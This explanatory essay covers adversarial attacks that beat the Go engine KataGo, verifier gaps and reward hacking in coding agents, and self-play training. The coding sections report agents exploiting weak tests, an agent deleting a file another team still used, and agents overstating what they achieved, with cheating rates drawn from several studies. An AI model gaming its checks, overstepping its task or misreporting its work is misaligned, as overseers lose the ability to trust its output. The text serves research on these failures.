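The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had left fewer ways to attack KataGo, which forced the adversary into a narrow one. In February 2024 the developers added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made KataGo form bigger, oblong rings, and it won more than half its games even at 65,536 visits.

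KataGo did not necessarily become easier to attack over this period. The two latest adversaries both started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, and the researchers had improved the training, for example by making KataGo play more as it would in the tests. The big-ring adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had happened on a form of the attack that was hard to improve.

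Still, the table gives no sign that a stronger KataGo with more ring training takes relatively more compute to beat. The three fine-tuned adversaries, including all their earlier training, took 13%, 13% and 9% of the compute that went into the networks they attacked, whereas the share should have risen if the first view were right.

The repair made search more useful. Before it, KataGo lost 72% of its games even with ten million visits. The May 2024 network lost 56% of its games to its adversary with fewer than 100,000 visits.

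Pelrine learned both of the later ring attacks and tried them on the December 2023 network. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrow ring attack against KataGo with 512 visits, because KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. He finally won by making his last threat against the ring with a move that also threatened to capture other valuable stones, so it looked ordinary. The big-ring attack was easier, and he won with it on his third attempt even though KataGo had 4,096 visits.

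### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not involve rings. They trained a version of the original adversary from before it discovered rings for about 1,700 chip-days against the December 2023 network. The adversary learned to win 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play. Its whole training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

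This attack depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of stones on the board. Without such a rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary has a dead group, and KataGo has a stone beside it that the adversary could capture.
2. KataGo adds a second stone next to its first, for no good reason, and the adversary captures both.
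3. KataGo now wants to capture one stone back, but this would restore the board to how it was before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to make a second eye, and its dead group comes back to life.

KataGo can escape if it has a strong threat elsewhere. Once the adversary answers the threat, the board is different and KataGo may recapture. The adversary therefore needs a board with few such threats.

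The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving away the two stones would not help KataGo even without the rule. In one of the published games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. Its gifts at moves 344 and 366 each revived a group, and it lost by 10.5 points.

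More search largely prevents the gift attack. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo at one visit, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He could set up the shapes, but KataGo did not give him the stones. After the developers added gift positions to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

The ring repair probably did not create this weakness. The gift adversary did badly against older networks, but Wu examined some of them and found that they also misjudged the positions it creates. KataGo seems to have had the weakness for a long time, and nobody noticed it until a search started from something other than rings.

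The gift adversary also found a weakness in the researchers' training setup. They had limited the number of moves in a game, and the program scored whatever was on the board at the limit, so the referee enforced the rules of Go perfectly but sometimes scored unfinished games. The adversary learned to prolong games with long series of captures and recaptures, until 59% of them hit the limit. The researchers worried that it was winning from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses cut the share to 22%, and then penalizing them more than any normal loss cut it to zero.

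### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers respond to attacks after people report them. Tseng and colleagues took a more systematic approach and had a victim and an adversary take turns training against each other. They started with the unrepaired 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained to beat the new victim.

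The victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary produced half as much training data as a game of self-play. As a result, about 10% of the data came from games against the adversary. When the researchers tested other mixtures beforehand, the victim often became worse at ordinary Go with much more of this data, and learned to resist the attack more slowly with much less.

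Within each round, the adversary moved on to harder versions of the victim as its win rate rose. In the first four rounds it started against a partly trained victim with 128 visits, and from the fifth it started against the finished victim with only 4. The last column gives a rough idea of how far it got:

| Round | Training the victim (chip-days) | Training the adversary (chip-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
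|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The victims rarely won every game, even though the adversary played terribly apart from its one trick.

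With at least 16 visits, each victim typically beat all the earlier adversaries as well, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. A commenter on the LessWrong post where Wu explained his theory had predicted that KataGo would instead keep forgetting what it had learned. It would learn to avoid rings in the top left corner, the adversary would switch to the top right, and KataGo would forget the first lesson while learning the second.

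But the adversaries kept finding new kinds of ring. In the second round, the adversary put a very large group inside the ring. In the fourth to sixth rounds, it claimed an area for itself, then let KataGo come in and cut off the part that would end up inside the ring. In the ninth round, it built a small diamond of four stones, which KataGo enclosed in a square. Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all.

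No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so its games test the finished defence. The adversary won 59% of games when the victim had 4,096 visits and 42% when the victim had 65,536. Training this adversary and all the earlier ones it was developed from took 26% of the compute used for the victim.

The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the victims from the first eight rounds. One started from the same early network as the gift adversary and still learned a ring attack, although that network did not yet use rings. It gets KataGo to build a ring with some loosely linked stones, surrounds the ring, and threatens to cut one of the links. KataGo protects the link by filling one of the ring's liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of its games against a victim using 512 visits, and training it took 5% as much compute as training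 the victim.

The other continued from the original cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more chip-days to win 91% of its games at 512 visits. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, this adversary passes for its first few moves, and it is unclear why this helps.

At 4,096 visits, however, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games. The defence can still fail when KataGo searches deeply. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against a victim with more than 512. The original adversary had also stalled for a while before it learned to beat deep search. So an adversary that stops improving may have run out of weaknesses to find, or it may be stuck on a poor version of the attack.

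The defence may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Some of this gap may instead be due to simplified training, since the researchers used only one set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

### Who has the advantage

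Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims, which seems to favour the defender. Once an attack is known, KataGo can learn to stop it with very little compute. All nine repairs together took 282 chip-days, or 1.3% of the compute used to train the original network. Tseng and colleagues think it may therefore be possible to protect a Go engine fully by training it on a large enough collection of attacks.

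Closing gaps this way is difficult because the defender has to find the attacks before training on them, so defending takes most of the compute that attacking does. The defender also has to deal with every variation of an attack, since any one that works is enough for the attacker. The researchers used about 4,400 chip-days on the nine repairs that produced the ninth victim and the eight new adversaries needed for them. Training the next adversary to beat that victim at high visits took about 1,000 chip-days, and training another to beat it at 512 visits took 211.

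Some evidence suggests that later attacks took more compute. In the first round, the adversary needed 238 chip-days to work up to a victim with 1,024 visits. In the ninth, it needed 1,005 chip-days to reach a victim with 512 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind this work, reports that beating the defended engines took more compute than beating an undefended KataGo.

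But the compute required did not rise steadily. About 420 of the chip-days in the fourth round went to a training schedule that the researchers later thought they could have skipped, and they stopped the sixth and eighth rounds early to save compute. After 500 chip-days, the adversary that attacks loosely linked rings was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, which was less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. The big-ring adversary needed only 293 extra chip-days to beat KataGo's main network in May 2024.

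Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the defended engines could overcome an attack by searching for longer. For comparison, they gave one copy of an engine a fixed amount of search and measured how much more another copy needed to beat it. Every defended engine needed a larger increase in search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat its own copy, although the adversary was far worse at Go.

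These results fit the coverage view in one respect, since KataGo quickly fixes its play in the positions it practises. They also support the idea that it has not learned the right rule. If it had, the shape of the group inside the ring would matter as little to it as to an amateur. The results are weaker evidence on whether a varied population would help. Each adversary in the nine rounds continued from the one before, so KataGo faced a series of similar attackers rather than several very different ones at once.

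The most obvious improvement would be a more efficient way to find attacks. One proposal, latent adversarial training, directly alters the values inside the network during training, so that it can learn to handle a failure before anyone finds a position that causes it. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the engine keep learning while attackers try to exploit it. This would remove an attacker's biggest advantage, the chance to practise against an opponent that doesn't change. Nobody has shown that either idea works for Go.

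### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still training. By July 2026, according to its training site, volunteers had contributed 95 million training games and the run had produced 944 networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that appeared in May 2024, because their modified version of the engine could not run it without extra work. In March and April 2026 the site added two strong new networks from outside contributors, and KataGo began using the larger one for self-play.

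KataGo has also started to use transformers. According to its release notes, version 1.16.5 had experimental support for training them, but the engine could not yet run them. By August 2026, KataGo had released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's Go games, switched to the strongest of these and reports fewer mistakes in complicated fights at almost the same speed, but it gives no results for rings. The researchers' own, much weaker transformer engine lost to the ring attack, so the new design alone is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

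Wu told Go Magic in an interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". The problem is hard to solve because there are so many different cases. The outcome of a fight around a ring can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how big their eyes are, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. If six such features could each take three values, there would be 729 kinds of ring. Wu expects the network to keep getting some rare combination wrong, however many examples the developers add.

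It is unclear whether the gap has closed in KataGo networks from after May 2024, because nobody appears to have published either a successful new attack on one or a serious attempt that failed. The May 2024 network held up well against the attacks known at the time, until researchers trained a new adversary against it.

A convincing test would train several new adversaries against a current network. Some should start from random weights, some from an early network that does not yet use rings, and some from the big-ring adversary. Each should be allowed well over the roughly 3,700 chip-days that the big-ring adversary took in total, because training can stall for a long time before it succeeds. If they all failed, at both ordinary and deep search, the ring gap would probably be closed for practical purposes, though only a proof could rule out every attack.

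A smaller experiment could show whether KataGo has learned a general rule about rings or just many separate cases. The developers could leave one kind of ring out of its training, such as those with a diamond inside, and then train an adversary to build only that kind. If KataGo defended as well against these rings as against the ones it had trained on, it would have learned something that applies to new shapes. If it lost, adding more examples would probably keep stopping old attacks without preventing the next one.

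## What a coding agent's verifier checks, and what it misses

Coding agents, which write and edit software, also learn from automatic verdicts, but their verdicts come from a test suite rather than a referee like KataGo's. A test suite runs the agent's code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Agents that write mathematical proofs get their verdicts from a proof checker. Any automatic checker whose verdict serves as the training reward is called a verifier.

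The rules of Go always determine the correct winner, but a test suite can pass code that doesn't work. A coding agent can therefore have gaps caused by errors in its verifier, as well as gaps like KataGo's, which occur even with a perfect referee.

### Training against tests

A typical training task comes from a real bug report. The agent receives the report and a copy of the project's code, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code before submitting its changes as a patch. The training system runs tests on the patched code to check that the bug is gone and that everything that worked before still works. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

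In a common version of this method, the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each reward with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the choices in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from the task.

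As in Go, a coding agent makes a long series of choices and receives one reward for all of them. A patch that only satisfies the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the bug. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that training can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem known as reward hacking.

### Coverage gaps and verifier gaps

A verifier gap occurs when the verifier accepts incorrect work, whereas a coverage gap occurs when the verdicts are correct but training never reached the situation where the agent fails, or reached it too rarely.

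Suppose an agent learns to write code that handles dates. If none of its training tasks involves a leap year, it may get leap years wrong. That is a coverage gap, because a task with a leap year would have exposed the mistake. Now suppose many tasks involve leap years, but their tests only use dates from ordinary years. This is a verifier gap, because code that ignores leap years passes the tests and training rewards it.

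KataGo's trouble with rings is a coverage gap, because the referee scored every game correctly. The closest thing to a verifier gap in the Go experiments was the researchers' move limit, which the gift adversary learned to exploit.

More training can make a verifier gap worse. Training put little pressure on KataGo to correct its mistake about rings, but it rewards a coding agent for repeating a mistake that its verifier accepts. Suppose that on a hard task an agent's honest attempts pass 20% of the time, while a shortcut that produces wrong code always passes. At first the agent takes the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts. If each round trains the agent to imitate only the attempts that passed, the odds of the shortcut grow fivefold per round. After five rounds, the agent takes it 76% of the time.

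On an easier task, where the honest approach passes 90% of the time, the shortcut's share would still be below 0.2% after five rounds. The calculation assumes that the honest approach never improves, which exaggerates the effect. It also assumes that the agent sometimes tries the shortcut, because training cannot reinforce something that never happens.

Training a coding model with exploitable tests does not always teach it to exploit them. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes trying many kinds of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with such tests. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

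### Referee, proof checker and test suite

Verifiers differ in what they examine and in whether anyone can run them again when it matters:

| Checker | What it examines | When it can run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game referee | The result of a finished game | After the game | How the agent would do in other games |
| Proof checker | Every step of one proof | Before anyone relies on the proof | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |
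| Test suite | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Before anyone uses the program | The program's behaviour on all other inputs |

The referee determines the winner only after the game ends, so it can't prevent a mistake. When KataGo doesn't respond to a threat to its ring of stones, the referee checks only that the move is legal.

A proof checker can certify each proof before anyone uses it. The agent writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. An agent that is weak in some area of mathematics may have coverage gaps as wide as KataGo's, but the checker rejects its invalid proofs, so the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

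On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is correct, the files compile, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid.

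Two of those grounds concern the statement. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Lean's own checker accepted all 175,187 modules and that the main theorems depend on only three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an extra assumption could make a false theorem provable.

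A checker cannot determine whether a statement is the one its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who wants to prove that a payment program never overdraws an account might write that the balance minus the payment is never below zero. With natural numbers, this is true of every program, including one that overdraws the account. The checker would accept the proof, but the proof would not show that the program prevents overdrafts.

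Proof checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's central checker and others in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers and users responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by using checkers that themselves come with a formal proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

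A test suite gives much weaker guarantees because it only samples what a program does. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a suite might try a few dozen. This often works well because many mistakes affect a large share of inputs, but it works badly when a mistake affects only unusual inputs or when training has favoured code that happens to work on the tested ones.

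### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 40% of an agent's attempts are correct, that correct attempts always pass, and that 5% of wrong attempts pass too. If training then raises the share of wrong attempts that pass to 50%, the results for 1,000 attempts change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts, all of which pass | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong attempts that pass | 30 | 300 |
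| Total passes | 430 | 700 |
| Chance that a passing attempt is correct | 93% | 57% |

The pass rate has risen from 43% to 70%, although the agent solves no more tasks than before. Someone who saw only the pass rate would think the agent had improved a lot.

In general, if c is the share of attempts that are correct and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass, the chance that a passing attempt is correct is

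c / (c + (1 − c) × f)

A more capable agent makes passes more trustworthy even if the tests stay weak. If 80% of attempts are correct and all of those pass, along with half of the wrong ones, then about 89% of passing attempts are correct. To judge a real agent, we need to estimate f, the fraction of wrong attempts that pass, using a better check than the tests themselves.

### Passing patches under stronger tests

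*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The projects' developers wrote each task's tests to check one particular fix. The researchers collected 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed these tests, and reran them against stronger tests.

The researchers strengthened the tests in two stages. They first identified code that the fix could affect and had a language model write tests for the parts that no test had run. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added new tests to reject them.

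The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, an agent had to send a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches that didn't convert other passwords to text still passed.

We can roughly estimate f from these numbers. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and 8,857 of the 15,000 attempts passed the stronger tests. If those are the correct ones, the other 6,143 were wrong, and the original tests had passed 2,184 of them, or 36%. That is much closer to the 50% in the worked example than to the 5%. An attempt that passed the original tests still had about an 80% chance of being correct, because the agents solved most of the tasks.

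The stronger tests had errors too. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required details of the original developer's fix that a correct patch might not share. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15% of the total.

Yu and colleagues closely examined 100 rejected patches and found that 47 contained faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They think training on test results encourages such shallow solutions. That is plausible, but they did not compare agents before and after this training, and people also write fixes that miss unusual cases.

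Other checks found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two of them. In a manual review of 251 patches from an early agent, 12.75% were wrong but passed. In a study of three later systems on SWE-bench Verified, 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025), which also used a language model to write extra tests, found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues found 251 tasks where stronger tests rejected at least one patch. As with attacks on Go engines, the number of weaknesses found depends partly on how hard people look.

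Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because models had probably learned from material about the older tasks. OpenAI then audited the new benchmark with AI agents and experienced engineers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the task never mentions. Using such tests as the reward in training teaches an agent to avoid good solutions.

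In OpenAI's audit, agents labelled 4.1% of tasks as having tests that check too little, and engineers labelled 9.4%. Yet when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by 16 percentage points on average, slightly more than they fell on SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer can easily judge tests adequate if nobody has yet written an incorrect patch that passes them.

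A good test suite has to accept correct patches as well as reject wrong ones, since a suite that failed every patch would have no verifier gap. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore measures both abilities in tests that agents write, using 619 tasks with known correct and incorrect patches.

### What maintainers would accept

Tests also miss much of what makes a patch useful. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

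The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, which a perfect test suite would have caught. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the half they rejected were not all wrong. A human contributor would normally respond to comments, but the agents had one attempt each and could not. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

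### How often agents cheat

An incorrect patch can pass because the agent made a mistake that the tests missed, or because the agent exploited the tests. Studies of cheating try to count the cases of exploitation, often using tasks where a shortcut is available.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the company repeated each variant five times. Some of the 20 models it tested scored as follows:

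| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance. The definition of cheating also covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

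Other tests give very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the lowest rate among 13 models was 0%. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat, successfully or not, in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

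If the earlier calculation is right, harder tasks should produce more cheating because an honest approach passes less often. METR's figure for long tasks is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that difficulty caused the cheating.

An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

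The effect carried over to new problems where agents had no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A model's cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the instructions and examples it receives, and a low rate for an agent working alone may not hold for a team.

Measuring cheating also requires a verifier. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its estimates of cheating in cybersecurity tasks as lower bounds because its AI monitor can miss cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared several ways to detect cheating on programming problems and found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases, while extra tests hidden from the agent added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by building shortcuts into the tasks so that a program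 can detect when an agent takes one.

### Signs that the problem is manageable

Making agents stronger does not have to make them exploit verifier gaps more. Gray Swan's results suggest that newer models often cheat less on these tasks. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which change in training helped.

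Better tests also help. Yu and colleagues spent an average of only $4.98 for each task whose tests they strengthened. These stronger tests could also serve as rewards in training, though an agent might then learn to exploit whatever the tests miss.

Evidence from ordinary work is also fairly reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief had asked staff to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and each developer was producing 2.09 times as many as before. The researchers link an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but cannot say how much of the rest came from AI.

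The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change. If 43% of the changes had been wrong, as in the pessimistic case of the worked example, the company would almost certainly have noticed.

The rate at which code changes are reversed is a weak verifier, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage.

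The company also had developers direct the agents and AI reviewers check most of the changes, so the results are better evidence about the whole process than about what tests alone would miss.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Coverage gaps are harder to identify in code than in Go, because a failed task may just be difficult. In the study of 802 developers, using AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference may reflect a coverage gap if agents had less practice with old, unusual code. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

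METR's risk report gives another hint. Agents were much less reliable on tasks where they could not improve their work step by step against a score. They made serious errors, justified doing easier versions of the task, and overstated what they had achieved. Training against a verifier needs tasks that a program can score, so it would tend to leave out tasks like these.

Good benchmark scores do not rule out coverage gaps. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models on SWE-Bench Pro copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out. Such a model could do much worse on a similar task with no solution to copy.

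In a cleaner test, researchers would reword a bug report, rename the variables and change irrelevant details without changing the fix needed. They could then compare an agent's results on the original and altered tasks, before and after training against a verifier. If the trained agent did much worse on the altered tasks, it would have learned something too narrow.

The Go results suggest using a search to choose the changes, because an agent might lose very little on average from random rewording and still fail badly on wording that a search finds. To separate coverage gaps from verifier gaps, researchers would need to judge the answers with a proof or with much stronger tests than those used in training.

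### Where the comparison with Go holds

KataGo is a good comparison for coverage gaps. A coding agent also generalises from a limited set of tasks, so correct verdicts and excellent average results could hide a serious weakness, as they did in KataGo. Perfect tests would make the agent's rewards accurate, but they wouldn't add the tasks missing from its training.

Go provides almost no evidence about verifier gaps, because KataGo never won by exploiting its referee. The evidence has to come from code, where weak tests are common and cheating rates vary widely between models and settings.

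Coding also differs from Go because most people who use a program are not trying to make it fail. A fault that affects one input in a million may do little harm in an office tool. But when software handles data from strangers, an attacker can choose that input every time, which is much closer to Go.

Developers also have options that a Go engine lacks during a game. They can delay a patch, run more tests, ask for a review, or reverse the change later. For some programs, they can ask for a formal proof. These checks can catch mistakes from either kind of gap before they do harm.

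Each kind of gap in the agent itself needs a different fix. More varied tasks can fill a coverage gap, but if the new tasks have weak tests, they also give the agent more chances to earn rewards for wrong code. Stronger tests, perhaps from a second agent trained to find the first agent's mistakes, can narrow a verifier gap but don't prepare the agent for situations that no task includes.

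## Whether a coder and a tester can close the gap by training against each other

Self-play could automatically supply the varied tasks and stronger tests that coding agents need. In self-play for code, one role, the setter, creates a task by planting a bug, inventing a puzzle or writing tests for a program, and the other, the solver, tries to solve it. A computer runs the code to decide whether the solver succeeded. The roles can be separate models but are often one model with two prompts. As the solver improves, the setter has to create harder tasks, so in principle training never runs out of material.

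### How Self-play SWE-RL works

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, to play both roles. Each round starts from a real software project that is ready to run. The model gets no bug reports or instructions for running the project's tests.

The setter explores the project, works out how to run its tests, and then breaks it, as prompted, by either deleting substantial pieces of code or undoing some of the project's past changes. It submits the bug, a list of test files, a script that runs them, a program that reads the results, and a patch that weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. The solver receives the broken project with the weakened tests. The reverse of the weakening patch serves as its bug report, showing the tests that its fix must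 pass.

Before the solver starts, the training system checks the bug by running the code:

- The test files must all come from the original project, and enough tests must pass on the original code.
- The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of those tests fail.
- Weakening the tests must make some of the failing tests pass.
- Every changed file must matter, so restoring any one of them must make at least one failing test pass again.

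The system also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before it scores a fix.

The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. It usually makes eight attempts at each bug, and the setter's reward depends on the share s that succeed:

| Outcome | Setter's reward |
|---|---|
| The bug fails a check | −1 |
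| All attempts succeed, or none do | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8s |

The setter earns 0.775 for a bug that one of eight attempts fixes, and 0.1 for a bug that four of eight fix. The system also turns failed fixes into new bugs, which look more like a programmer's mistakes than deleted code does.

Training took 150 steps and about 2.5 billion tokens on 512 H100 chips. The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, although both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the solver never saw such descriptions in training. Throughout the run, the model scored higher than one trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests.

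Wei and colleagues then varied the method to see what had helped. Training only to fix bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than training to both set and fix them. A setter with no detailed guidance mostly made trivial one-line changes. But a setter rewarded only for passing the checks, whatever the solve rate, did almost as well as one with the full reward, so the contest between the two roles seems to have contributed little. The researchers suspect that the setter can learn too little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy number.

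Checking the proposed tasks may matter more than having the coder and tester compete. In experiments where a model had to predict what short programs print, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the execution check on proposed tasks made training collapse irreversibly, whichever rewards the roles received.

The gains also depend on the model and the scale. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran its own version of Self-play SWE-RL on a different model, starting from only 101 issues. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, about as much as scores varied between repeated evaluations. In a separate check of 63 generated tasks, the model failed all four attempts on 47 and passed all four on 3. It learned nothing from those 50 tasks (79%) because all four attempts at each had the same result.

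### Puzzles and tests

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model acting as setter writes a short Python program and an input instead of drawing on a real software project. Python runs the program to get the output. The solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits some examples. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. The setter earns 1 − s, where s is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, but earns nothing if all attempts succeed or all fail.

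The verifier is close to a perfect referee for the first two kinds of task, because running the program shows whether an answer is correct, but for the third it can only test the solver's program on a few examples. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.0 points on coding benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics benchmarks, and larger models gained more overall. Wei and colleagues object that someone who learned only from a Python interpreter could master Python but would miss the much greater knowledge in real projects.

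*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a tester as separate models, because a single model that sees its own code can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests. The tester reads the coder's program and writes five tests meant to make it fail. A known correct solution is used to check each test and correct the expected answer if the tester got it wrong. Tests that the coder fails go into a "Mistake Book" and stay in training until the coder passes them.

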